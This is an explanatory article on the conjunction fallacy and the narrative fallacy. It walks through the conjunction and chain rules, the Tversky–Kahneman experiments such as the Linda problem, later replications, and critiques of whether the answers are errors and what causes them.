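# The conjunction fallacy, the narrative fallacy and why detailed scenarios seem more likely than they are

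## What adding detail does to the probability of a forecast

The conjunction fallacy is the error of rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone, although "A and B" can come true only if A does. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, documented it among students and practising physicians. The error matters for forecasting because people often describe the future in scenarios, which present possible events as a connected series. Each event added to a scenario lowers its probability or at best leaves it unchanged, yet often makes the scenario more convincing. The essayist Nassim Taleb used the name "narrative fallacy" for the related habit of forcing facts into a causal story and then overrating how well one understands them. People can also underestimate an outcome's probability, either because nobody has spelled out how it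 might happen or because they multiply so many doubtful steps that a real possibility seems to have almost no chance.

In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked students at the University of British Columbia to judge forecasts for 1983. Half of the students judged a short forecast, that a massive flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged a longer one, that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. Any year that fulfilled the longer forecast would also fulfill the short one. But a hurricane or a failed dam could have drowned as many people without an earthquake in California, and that would have fulfilled only the short forecast.

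### The conjunction rule and the chain rule

Under the extension rule, an event is at least as probable as any other event whose possibilities it includes. This implies the conjunction rule, that "A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone or B alone. Two dice can total 10 in three of 36 ways (4 and 6, 5 and 5, 6 and 4), so a forecast that they will total 10 has a probability of 1/12. Adding that the dice will match leaves only 5 and 5, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Adding instead that neither die will show less than 4 leaves the probability at 1/12, because every total of 10 already meets that condition. Adding a detail therefore lowers a forecast's probability unless the rest of the forecast already guarantees that detail.

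The rule holds even for events that cannot be repeated and whose odds are unknown. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of the man in the next seat on a plane. His chance of being unmarried is the sum of two others, the chance that he has never married and the chance that he is a widower or divorced, even though there is only one such man and nobody has frequency data for him. The rule also holds whether or not the events influence each other. It does not supply the probabilities themselves. Two people can disagree widely about the chance of a Californian earthquake and both follow the rule, provided that neither rates the earthquake and flood together as more likely than the flood alone.

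The conjunction rule sets only a ceiling. To find out how far below it a detailed forecast lies, one needs the chain rule, which for three events reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Tsun, in *Independence*, a chapter of a textbook on probability for computing, uses a shuffled pack to show how the probabilities of successive events multiply. The probability of drawing the ace of spades, then the 10 of clubs, then the 4 of diamonds is 1/52 × 1/51 × 1/50, since each draw leaves one card fewer for the next. This rule follows from the definition of conditional probability alone, by which P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Treating "A and B" as a single event and applying the definition again brings in C, and the same step can be repeated for every other event in the forecast. The lecturer in a recording from MIT OpenCourseWare draws the rule as a branching tree,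 in which a scenario is one path from the root to a leaf and its probability is the product of its branches. No branch has a probability above 1, so a longer path can never be more probable than the shorter path it extends.

The words "given A" matter because the first event can change the chance of the second. In another of Tsun's examples, someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it three times. One coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other 90%, so the chance of heads on the first toss is 60%. A first head makes it likelier that the person is holding the 90% coin, which raises the chance of a second head to 75%. After two heads, the chance of a third is 84%. Multiplying these three figures gives a 37.8% chance of three heads, whereas a careless forecaster who used 60% for every toss would get about 22%. Steps in a scenario often share a cause in this way, which makes their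 combined probability harder to work out than it looks.

Suppose a company plans to have a new product on sale by a fixed date. The plan has ten stages, and each has a 90% chance of succeeding if all the earlier ones did. The chance that the plan is still on course is 81% after two stages, 59% after five, 48% after seven and about 35% after ten (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). The plan will probably fail, even though each stage is likely to succeed. For the plan to have a 90% chance of success, each stage would need a chance of about 99%.

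People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which participants chose between two bets. One paid if they drew a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. The other paid if they drew a single red marble from a bag that was half red. A significant majority preferred the seven draws, even though that bet had a 48% chance of winning and the single draw had a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from the 90% and adjust it downwards too little. The gap here is only two percentage points, but the same habit makes people much too optimistic about plans with many stages.

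### Three questions that readers run together

The 35% is the probability of the scenario as written. Someone who only wants to buy the product needs the probability of the target outcome (the event a reader cares about), whether it happens in the scenario's way or another. For example, the company might fail at stage six, buy the missing part from a rival and still sell on time. An investor who has just heard that the first five stages went well needs the probability of the outcome given that those stages succeeded.

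A small network, again from Tsun, shows how much the answers can differ. A message can travel from point A to point D through B or C, so each path has two links. Suppose every link works 90% of the time, independently of the others.

| Question | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the path through B work? | 0.9 × 0.9 | 81% |
| Does the message arrive by either path? | 0.81 + 0.81 − 0.81 × 0.81 | 96% |
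| Does it arrive, given that the link from A to B works? | 0.9 + 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.81 | 98% |

The subtraction in the lower two rows removes the cases that would otherwise count twice, those in which both paths work.

An outcome is therefore at least as probable as any scenario that ends in it, and may be much more probable. A critic who shows that a ten-stage story is improbable has not shown that its ending is improbable. An advocate can make the opposite mistake by arguing convincingly that the early events would lead to the ending, then treating the ending as likely without asking how likely the early events are. Tversky and Kahneman think people make this mistake easily because they find it more natural to judge how probable an effect is given its cause than how probable it is that both occur, and the first, higher figure then raises their estimate of the second.

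People make the opposite error with outcomes that can happen in many ways, and underestimate their probability. Bar-Hillel's participants could also bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was only 10% red. The probability is 52%, but most of them preferred a single draw with a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman connect this error with the risks of complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which malfunction if any essential part fails. Each part is unlikely to fail, and people's estimates for the whole system stay too close to that small probability, so they underestimate the chance that at least one part will fail.

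### Plausibility and its neighbours

Plausibility is how well a description hangs together and fits what a person believes. It is not a probability and need not fall as a description grows longer, but people use it as a clue to probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) suggest in *Availability* that when an event seems too unusual for past cases to help, people construct stories that lead from the present to the event. They then judge its likelihood by how plausible the stories are or how hard they were to produce. One compelling story may be enough to make the event seem probable, and it can also keep people from thinking of other stories, especially ones that end differently. Here, "plausibility bias" means treating the plausibility of a description as if it were its probability.

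Representativeness means judging an outcome's probability by how well it resembles the person, process or situation it comes from. Resemblance and frequency usually go together, but not always. Tversky and Kahneman asked Stanford undergraduates whether it was more representative of a female student at the university to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds or more than 135 pounds, and 68% chose the narrow range. In a different group, 78% said that more of the women weighed over 135 pounds. Most students could tell which class was larger when asked about numbers. People make mistakes when they answer a question about probability by judging resemblance instead.

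Availability is judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples or images come to mind. It too is a reasonable guide most of the time, since common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but vivid and recent things are also easier to recall. Road accidents seem more likely to people for a while after they pass an overturned car.

Overconfidence is being more confident than one's accuracy warrants. Researchers often measure it by asking people for a range that they are 98% sure contains an unknown quantity. The true value should fall outside about 2% of these ranges. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed in 1974, it fell outside about 30% of them.

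### Asking one group or two

An experimenter can test the conjunction rule by showing the same people both descriptions and asking which is more probable, as in the Linda problem. Another way is to show each description to a different group and compare the average answers, as with the two floods. Tversky and Kahneman call a violation a conjunction fallacy if people make it when comparing the descriptions directly, and a conjunction error if it appears only between groups.

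The students who read about an earthquake and a flood gave the combination a probability of 3.1% on average, while those who read only about a flood gave it 2.2% (both figures are geometric means). This is a conjunction error, although no individual student contradicted himself or herself. A person who sees "flood" beside "earthquake and flood" may take "flood" to mean a flood without an earthquake, and could then rank it lower without making an error. Using separate groups avoids this problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that people who see only one statement have no reason to read it that way.

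The drawback is that the two groups have different things in mind. The longer forecast reminded its readers that a Californian earthquake could cause a flood, and readers of the shorter one may not have thought of it. The comparison also doesn't show which estimate is wrong, as one participant remarked in an online discussion of the conjunction fallacy, and both may be. If 3.1% was right for the earthquake flood, the other group gave too low an estimate for floods in general. If 2.2% was right for all floods, the earthquake group's estimate was too high, and by more than the difference between the two figures, because some of that 2.2% covers floods caused by hurricanes and dams.

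Still, separate judgment is closer to ordinary life, where a newspaper reader or a minister normally sees one forecast without a shorter version to compare it with. Tversky and Kahneman observe that even a sophisticated judge, given a single event, would find it very difficult to make sure that no narrower version would have seemed more probable.

### What detail is good for

The forecast "inflation will continue so long as prices rise" is certain to be right, but it is useless because it tells the listener nothing. Tversky and Kahneman propose a "maxim of value", under which a speaker who is unsure whether a statement is true should multiply how informative it would be if true by the probability that it is true. A forecast that inflation will end the year between 6% and 9% may then be worth more than a forecast of between 3% and 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Suppose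 the narrow range has a 60% chance of being right and the wide one 90%, and a listener would find the narrow one twice as useful if it were right. If the usefulness of the wide range is 1, the narrow forecast is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the wide one 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

Detail also makes a forecast easier to check. Predicting a flood caused by an earthquake gives observers something to look for before the water rises, and more ways to find the prediction wrong. Tversky and Kahneman similarly argue that a scientific hypothesis must risk refutation to be valuable, though it loses value once refutation is nearly certain. They also think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability. But they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, because adding a cause to make the story more coherent can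 raise the estimate when it should lower it.

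## The conjunction fallacy and the experiments that established it

Tversky and Kahneman designed problems in which adding a detail made a description narrower but also made examples of it easier to recall, or brought it closer to what people expected. In one, students at the University of British Columbia estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would find in four pages of a novel. Another group estimated how many seven-letter words would have "n" as their sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in that position, and so do words such as "present" and "content", so the estimates for "n" should have been higher. But the median was 13.4 for "ing" and only 4.7 for "n". Words ending in "ing" are easier to think of: students given a minute to list as many as they could came up with 6.4 on average, against 2.9 for words with "n" in sixth place.

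In the best known of the problems, the added detail makes a description fit a person better. Students read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable:

- She teaches in an elementary school.
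- She works in a bookstore and takes yoga.
- She is an active feminist.
- She is a psychiatric social worker.
- She belongs to the League of Women Voters.
- She is a bank teller.
- She sells insurance.
- She is a bank teller and an active feminist.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote the description of Linda to suit a feminist and not a bank teller. A separate group of 88 students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, and 85% put "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". That order is reasonable, because "feminist bank teller" describes her better than "bank teller". But most of the students who ranked the statements by probability also put "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", including 89% of undergraduates with no background in statistics. That is an error, because every feminist bank teller is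 a bank teller. In a similar problem about Bill, an intelligent but lifeless man who had been good at mathematics, 92% made the same error, judging it more probable that he was an accountant who played jazz as a hobby than that he played jazz as a hobby.

Other students saw a list with only one of the two critical statements, and their rankings were much the same. This surprised Tversky and Kahneman, who had expected people to notice the overlap and correct for it when they saw both statements.

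### Attempts to remove the effect

People can miss that one statement in a list of eight includes another, so the two psychologists tried a series of what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make the overlap obvious. They began by cutting the list to "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" and asking which was more probable.

To keep people from reading "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist", Tversky and Kahneman had another group rate each statement on a nine-point scale, from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely", instead of choosing between them. This group gave the feminist bank teller an average of 5.6 and the bank teller 3.5. For a third group, the researchers added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the bank teller statement. They also asked some students, without mentioning probability, which statement they would bet on to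 win $10.

| What the students did | Number | Favoured the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rated both statements | 119 | 82% |
| Rated both, with the "whether or not" wording | 75 | 57% |
| Chose a statement to bet on | 60 | 56% |
| Rated both, after several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

The "whether or not" wording and the bet both helped, but students still chose wrongly more than half the time, so they would have done better by tossing a coin. When Tversky and Kahneman gave each version to a different group, the plain bank teller received an average rating of 3.3, the bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist received 3.9, and the feminist bank teller received 4.5. The first two descriptions mean the same thing, but merely mentioning feminism made the second seem more likely.

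Explaining the rule did not persuade most students either. Another 58 students read two arguments and chose the one they found more convincing. One argument was that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because some bank tellers are not feminists and she could be one of them. The other was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The argument from resemblance was chosen by 65% of the students.

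Interviews afterwards showed that students without statistical training had generally noticed that one statement included the other. They accepted the conjunction rule in the abstract, but did not see that it determined the answer. Few tried to defend their answers, and one said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Tversky and Kahneman compare them to a young child who watches someone pour water into a taller glass. The child expects the amount to stay the same, but it looks like more, and the child does not yet know whether to rely on the expectation or the appearance.

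### What statistical training changed

The list of eight statements also went to two better-trained groups. Medical students and graduate students in psychology and education, who had all taken at least one statistics course, had an error rate of 90% on the Linda problem. Doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, who had taken several advanced courses in probability, statistics and decision theory, had an error rate of 85%. Both rates were about the same as the undergraduates' 89%.

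Training seemed to matter only when the overlap between the statements was easy to see. When rating just two statements, 36% of graduate students in the social sciences made the error, compared with 82% of undergraduates. The graduate students were the first group in the series to rate "bank teller" higher on average than "feminist bank teller", 3.8 against 3.5. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that training had taught people to overrule their impression of how well "feminist bank teller" fit Linda once they noticed that the conjunction rule applied, but had not changed the impression itself. The comparison probably overstates the effect of training somewhat, because the groups differed in more than the courses they had taken. The graduate students were at Berkeley and Stanford, and the undergraduates were at British Columbia.

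Knowledge of the subject did not prevent the error either, since practising physicians made it when they ranked a patient's likely symptoms.

### Tennis and dice

The fallacy also appears in predictions about sport, even though people often reason better about sport and gambling, where chance plainly plays a part. In October 1980, a few months after Björn Borg had won his fifth Wimbledon title, 93 people in Oregon imagined that he had reached the 1981 final and ranked four possible results. On average, they ranked winning the match as most likely, followed by losing the first set but winning the match, losing the first set, and winning the first set but losing the match. Seventy-two percent ranked "lose the first set but win the match" above "lose the first set". People expected Borg to win, so adding a win made a lost first set easier to believe.

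The respondents might have understood "lose the first set" to mean that Borg would also lose the match. To check, Tversky and Kahneman showed 56 other students the set-by-set results of imaginary matches and asked which of the four descriptions each result fitted. Nearly all said that "lose the first set" fitted a match that Borg won after losing the first set.

The dice problem contained neither the word "probability" nor the word "and". It involved a die with four green faces and two red ones, which the experimenters would roll 20 times. Students picked one of three sequences and would win $25 if it turned up anywhere in the 20 rolls:

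- RGRRR
- GRGRRR
- GRRRRR

GRGRRR is RGRRR with an extra G in front, so it cannot appear unless RGRRR appears too. Over 20 rolls, RGRRR appears about 12% of the time and GRGRRR about 8%. Even so, 65% of the 125 students who played for real money bet on GRGRRR, as did 62% of those who only imagined playing. Two thirds of the die's faces are green, and GRGRRR, with two greens in six rolls, looks more like what such a die would produce than RGRRR, with one in five. When 50 other people ranked the sequences by how well they represented the die, 88% put GRGRRR first.

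When the extra G came at the end, 63% of a new group still preferred RGRRRG to RGRRR, even though the longer sequence begins with the shorter one. But when 88 Stanford students read an argument for each of the two original sequences, 76% chose the correct argument, which was that a bet on RGRRR wins whenever a bet on GRGRRR does. A much smaller share of people chose the correct argument in the equivalent test about Linda. Tversky and Kahneman thought that games of chance and bets encourage people to consider the cases in which each option would pay.

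Real money made no visible difference to the dice bets, but later experiments suggest that it helps a little. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) combined studies with 3,276 participants in total. On average, 55% of answers were correct when people could earn money for them, compared with 45% when they could not. Larger payments worked no better than small ones.

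### Details that supply a cause

In all the problems so far, people have an idea of a person, a player or a die, and the added detail fits that idea while the original statement fits it badly. Tversky and Kahneman call this the M → A structure, where M is the model people have in mind (their idea of Linda) and A is the added detail (her feminism). The error comes from the fit between M and A. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the feminist bank teller as less probable than the bank teller. The detail doesn't have to fit the original statement, and people see feminist and bank teller as a slightly odd combination.

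In the A → B structure, the added detail (A) makes the original event (B) easier to explain. The researchers told 115 students about a health survey of men of all ages in British Columbia. They asked whether it was more probable that Mr. F., picked at random from the survey, had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Nothing about Mr. F. suggested that he was old, yet 58% chose the second option, in which his age makes the heart attack less surprising.

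To test whether the link between age and heart attacks caused the errors, Tversky and Kahneman made the age describe a different man. Another 90 students chose between "Mr. F. has had a heart attack" and "Mr. F. has had a heart attack and Mr. G. is over 55", where the two men were unrelated. The error rate fell to 29%, so the link seems to account for about half of the original errors. The rest must have another cause, since Mr. G.'s age could not explain Mr. F.'s heart attack.

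Students with statistical training also made the error less often when the question asked for percentages. Students estimated what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. Of those with no statistics training, 65% gave a higher figure for the combination, compared with 28% of advanced Stanford undergraduates who had taken at least one statistics course. Some students may have thought they were estimating what percentage of the men over 55 had had heart attacks. But when a new group answered that question, their average was 59%, while the students who had made the error had given an average of 45% for the combination. The researchers think the strong link between age and heart attacks raised the estimates without students actually answering the wrong question.

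Adding a motive can have the same effect as adding a cause. In another problem, John P. is a meek, married importer with a conviction for smuggling, and the police are investigating him again. One group of students ranked the likelihood of several possible findings, including that he was a drug addict and that he had killed one of his employees. A second group read instead that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". This version is less probable because he might have killed for another reason, such as revenge or self-defence. But 50% of the students who read it ranked it as more likely than drug addiction, compared with 23% of those who read only about a killing.

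Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely on its own and is not obvious. An obvious motive adds little because readers have already thought of it. When readers learn of a motive they had not considered, they may reasonably decide that Mr. P. is more likely to have killed someone than they had assumed. But they should then raise their estimate for a killing of any kind, and keep it above their estimate for a killing to silence a witness.

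Sometimes each part of a combination makes the other more believable. Peter, a college runner whose best time for the mile that season is 4:06, is training for a regional meet. Stanford students ranked several predictions, including that he would run the second half-mile in under 1:55, that he would run the mile in under four minutes, and that he would do both. A fast second half would help him break four minutes, and 76% of the students ranked the combination above at least one of its parts, while 48% ranked it above both. Averaging the probabilities of the two parts cannot explain ranking it above both, because an average would lie between them. The same students followed the rule when the overlap was obvious from a single number, and none thought Peter more likely to run the mile in under 4:00 than in under 4:06.

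Causal details matter more for forecasting than details that fit a description, because forecasts usually present a chain of events, each a reason to expect the next, rather than a character sketch like Linda's. The Californian earthquake was a reason to expect the flood in this way, and professional forecasters made the same kind of error about a diplomatic crisis. A writer can therefore make an outcome seem more likely by giving it a plausible cause, preferably one that readers would not have thought of. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a lawyer who strengthens a case by filling gaps in the evidence with guesses about the motive or the method.

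Fit can still affect how likely a scenario seems, especially when a reader has firm ideas about a government or a company. In another of the problems, people thought a violent policeman was more likely to have dealt in heroin and recently assaulted a suspect than to have dealt in heroin. They expected an assault from him, though it did not explain the drug dealing.

### Later replications

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, included the Linda problem in a long survey of 2,058 people recruited to reflect the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each person rated either the bank teller or the feminist bank teller on a six-point scale, on which 2 meant "very improbable", 3 "somewhat probable" and 4 "moderately probable". The averages were 2.43 for the bank teller and 3.38 for the feminist bank teller. About three weeks later the same people rated the same statements again,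 and the averages were 2.52 and 3.35. The second round mainly confirms that their answers were stable, but the first is good evidence that the effect survives among ordinary adults more than 40 years later. Because no one rated both statements, the result is a conjunction error and does not show how many people would have made the mistake in a direct comparison.

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) had a more mixed result in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance and recruited 1,032 people online to repeat a 2001 experiment. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, or how many were bank tellers and feminists. The average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers and 18.8 for feminist bank tellers, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

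The same participants also read about James, the child of a musician and a painter, who dropped out of college and went to Asia to learn crafts. They estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him would be Republicans and 15.2 would be Republicans who were also artists, so the error did not appear. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the description of James was not strong enough. Participants thought that 58 of 100 people like Linda would be feminists, but only 36 of 100 people like James would be artists. This fits the idea that the error depends on how well the added detail matches the description. It also means that finding the error with Linda does not guarantee finding it with another character.

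In the problems about Linda and James, people had to guess how common bank tellers or artists were. Other experiments tell people all the odds. In one game, a single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag, while a team of two wins only if both members draw one. If the single player and one team member each have two blue chips among ten, and the other team member has eight, the single player has a 20% chance of winning and the team has a 16% chance. In a study by Fisk and Slattery, 29% of adults still expected the team to win. When the single player had eight blue chips instead of two, only 9% did.

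Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, gave adults problems about chips and problems about people in three small studies. Adults who made more errors about chips also tended to make more errors about people. This could be because resemblance caused both kinds of error, or because some people were simply worse at probability. Asking adults to think aloud reduced their errors about people but not about chips, which suggests that the two kinds of error don't have quite the same cause. Among children, the two were correlated only at ages 10 and 11.

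### What the error rates measure

These percentages don't measure how often people break the conjunction rule in ordinary life. Tversky and Kahneman tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems, but they say they designed the problems to produce errors. The rates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. For example, far fewer students made the heart-attack error when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. Added detail doesn't always make a description seem more probable. When the researchers combined "plays jazz for a hobby" with "bored by music", people rated the combination as less probable than either part, because the parts contradict each other.

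On the other hand, people can overestimate the probability of a detailed description without breaking the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman regard the conjunction fallacy as an extreme symptom of a more general tendency to overestimate what seems representative or comes easily to mind. The fallacy occurs only when the overestimate is large enough to push the narrower description above the broader one. Different groups of participants estimated that, of 100 people like James, 36 were artists, 18.4 were Republicans and 15.2 were both. These estimates don't break the rule, but they imply that more than four in five of the Republicans were artists, compared with 36% of all people like James, so 15.2 is almost certainly too high.

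## Whether it is an error, and what produces it

Critics have long argued that people who think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller may not be making a mistake. The conjunction rule applies to their answers only if they understand the question as the experimenter does and judge both statements on the same evidence. Other researchers accept that most of these answers are errors but disagree about what mental process produces them, and therefore about which details make a scenario seem more likely than it is.

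Tversky and Kahneman called an error a fallacy only if most people who made it would agree, once the problem was explained, that their reasoning was at fault and that they should have known better. People who had only misread the question would say that they had known the answer all along. In an early study, most respondents thought a person was more likely to be a physical education teacher than a teacher. Tversky and Kahneman did not treat this as a clear error, because people may use "teacher" in a sense that leaves out physical education, much as "animal" often leaves out insects. But when 24 physicians were shown that they had ranked a patient's symptoms wrongly, they did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

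### Whether people misunderstand the question

It is odd to ask someone to compare a group with another group that contains it. Listeners usually assume that a speaker is being cooperative, so they may look for a reading that makes sense of the question and take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist.

The rating scales and the "whether or not" wording were meant to prevent this reading, but many students still made the error. Tversky and Kahneman also checked for this reading among physicians who had ranked the symptoms of a woman with a blood clot in her lungs by how likely they were. The physicians tended to rank partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such cases, as less likely than partial paralysis with shortness of breath. Afterwards, 60 of 62 said they had taken each symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms rather than her only one.

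A more direct check is to include the suspected reading among the options. If people can choose "bank teller and not a feminist", they have no reason to read "bank teller" the same way, since a cooperative speaker would not offer one option twice. *The conjunction fallacy* (Tentori, Bonini and Osherson, 2004) used this method. The error was less frequent than in the original problems but still common, according to Katya Tentori's review, *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning* (2020).

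Another objection concerns the word "probable". Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that it has many everyday meanings, including "plausible" and "credible". Listeners expect what they are told to be relevant, but Linda's description is irrelevant if "probable" has its mathematical sense, because the question can then be answered without it. Listeners therefore settle on a meaning that makes the description relevant, such as "plausible", and a feminist bank teller is the more plausible character.

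To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom made the usual choice, which breaks the conjunction rule. The students then explained the German word for "probability" as if to someone who did not know it. Only seven of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical explanation. However, the most common explanation was "possibility", and the usual choice is still wrong if probability means possibility, because if Linda could be a feminist bank teller, she could be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman note that the conjunction rule also holds in formal theories of possibility.

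In their next experiment, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked some students how good an example Linda was of each group before asking which statement was most probable. The extra question gave the description a purpose and discouraged students from repeating their first answer when asked about probability. The error rate was 59%, compared with 88% among students asked only about probability. When students thought aloud, the rate was 27% with the extra question and 82% without it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why thinking aloud made the extra question so much more effective.

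This is the best evidence that the wording matters, but it does not show that the students who answered correctly understood the rule. Sixteen of those who answered both questions aloud ranked "feminist bank teller" last. Five of them mentioned that one group included the other, while seven said nobody could be both a feminist and a bank teller.

Researchers can test for the fallacy without using the word "probable" by asking people to bet, since the payment depends only on what happens. Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002), in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, found the fallacy as often with bets as with ordinary questions about probability. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, told participants that both events had to happen for a combined bet to pay, and still found frequent errors. The results with bets also weaken the suggestion that people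 choose the more informative statement instead of the more probable one, since a bet doesn't pay more for being informative.

Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, examined the word "and". "Tom invited friends and colleagues" usually means he invited people from either group, not only people who were both. If participants read "bank teller and feminist" this way, they would be right to rate it as more probable than "bank teller". But Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, used the same procedure to check how participants understood "and", and their two experiments contradicted the earlier results.

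Gigerenzer (1991) objected more broadly in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that probability theory concerns how often things happen and does not apply to a single case such as Linda, so no answer about her could violate it. But someone who pays more for a bet on two events both happening than for the same bet on one of them has overpaid, even if the events can happen only once. People also made the error when they estimated how many words in a novel end in "ing", which is a question about frequency. Researchers also disputed whether asking for frequencies removes the error in the Linda problem, and Hertwig and Kahneman investigated this together in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001).

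Misunderstanding therefore explains some of the 85% error rate in the two-statement Linda problem, but probably not most of it. Tentori's review concludes that a suitable problem can produce errors in more than half of judgments even when carefully worded. Tentori has argued one side of this dispute for years, but several of the experiments behind her conclusion used bets, so a misreading of "probable" is unlikely to explain their results.

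### Whether a detailed report deserves more trust

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann defended the usual answer in a different way. People rarely know how far to trust an informant, so they judge the informant by what he or she says. If part of a report is likely to be true, the informant seems more reliable, and the rest of the report becomes easier to believe. A reader could therefore be right to believe a detailed report from one stranger more than a bare report from another.

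Suppose a newsletter writer is equally likely to be an insider, who knows what will happen, or a guesser, who answers every question by tossing a coin. Before reading the newsletter, a subscriber thinks there is a 20% chance that the finance minister will resign this month and a 90% chance that the central bank will hold interest rates. The two events are unrelated.

If the subscriber asked only about the minister in 2,000 such cases, half of them with an insider, the insiders would predict 200 resignations and always be right. The guessers would predict 500 and be right 100 times. The minister would therefore resign in 300 of the 700 cases in which the writer predicted it, or 43%.

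If the subscriber also asks about interest rates, the insiders predict in 180 cases that the minister will resign and the bank will hold rates, and the guessers predict this in 250. The minister resigns in all 180 of the insiders' cases and in 50 of the guessers' 250. The bank also holds rates in 45 of those 50.

| What the writer predicts | Chance that the writer is an insider | Chance that the minister resigns | Chance that the minister resigns and rates hold |
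|---|---|---|---|
| A resignation | 29% | 43% | 39% |
| A resignation and steady rates | 42% | 53% | 52% |

The extra prediction makes the writer more credible, which raises the probability of a resignation from 43% to 53%. A subscriber who has read the detailed forecast is right to give both events together a probability of 52%, even though one who has read only the bare forecast gives the resignation alone 43%. The two subscribers have different evidence, but within each row the evidence is the same, and both events together are less probable than the resignation alone.

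The argument could therefore justify some conjunction errors found by comparing different groups' answers, and perhaps the answers of someone who imagines each statement coming from a different informant. But it cannot justify a student's bet on the narrower statement about Linda when the student sees both statements on one page.

The benefit also depends on how unreliable informants choose their details. If every guesser who predicted a resignation also added the safe prediction about interest rates, 180 insiders and 500 guessers would give the detailed forecast. The probability of a resignation would then be 41%, slightly lower than after the bare forecast.

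Jarvstad and Hahn (2009), in *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy*, tested whether people reason in this way. They told 60 students at Cardiff about Bill, the lifeless man who was good at mathematics, and asked how much they would believe various statements about him if they heard them from someone. One group rated a combination of one likely and one unlikely statement. A second group rated a combination with an extra likely statement, which should have made the informant more credible and the error more common. A third rated one with an extra unlikely statement, which should have had the opposite effect. The error rates were 60% for the original combination, 60% with the extra likely statement and 45% with the extra unlikely one, and the differences were not statistically significant. The test was weak because each group had only 20 students and the students did not find the "extra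 likely" statement especially likely.

Jarvstad and Hahn ran a later set of experiments, reported in *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy* (2011), and again found that added statements did not change the error rate as predicted. The model also predicts more errors when the statements come from reliable sources, but the experiments did not show this either. Participants did infer how reliable a source was from how likely its statements were. People therefore seem capable of the reasoning that Bovens and Hartmann describe, but it does not explain most of the errors in the standard problems.

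### Resemblance, averaging and confirmation

Tversky and Kahneman explain the Linda problem by representativeness, which predicts that a detail will make a statement seem more probable if it makes the statement match the person better. Their results fit this prediction closely. The correlation between how probable people thought the statements were and how well other people thought they matched was 0.98 for Linda and 0.96 for Bill. But Gigerenzer and other critics complained that the idea was too vague to predict when the fallacy would occur or how common it would be.

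The averaging explanation gives more exact predictions. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that Linda is a bank teller and an 80% chance that she is a feminist might put the chance of both somewhere in between, perhaps at 45%. Adding any detail more probable than the original statement should then raise the estimate, even if the two are unrelated, and a more probable detail should raise it further.

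Some errors look like the result of averaging the probabilities of the two events. For example, students still made errors when the age in the heart-attack problem belonged to Mr. G, an unrelated man. Tversky and Kahneman accept that averaging may explain some errors, particularly when people are given the probabilities as numbers. It would also explain why some adults expected the team to beat the single player at drawing blue chips.

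But averaging doesn't account for how the parts are related. People think a student is more likely to be in the top half of the class in both mathematics and physics than in the top half in one and the bottom half in the other. Each placing has a 50% chance, so averaging would make the two combinations equally likely. People also often ranked the runner Peter's two feats together as more likely than either one alone, which is further evidence against averaging.

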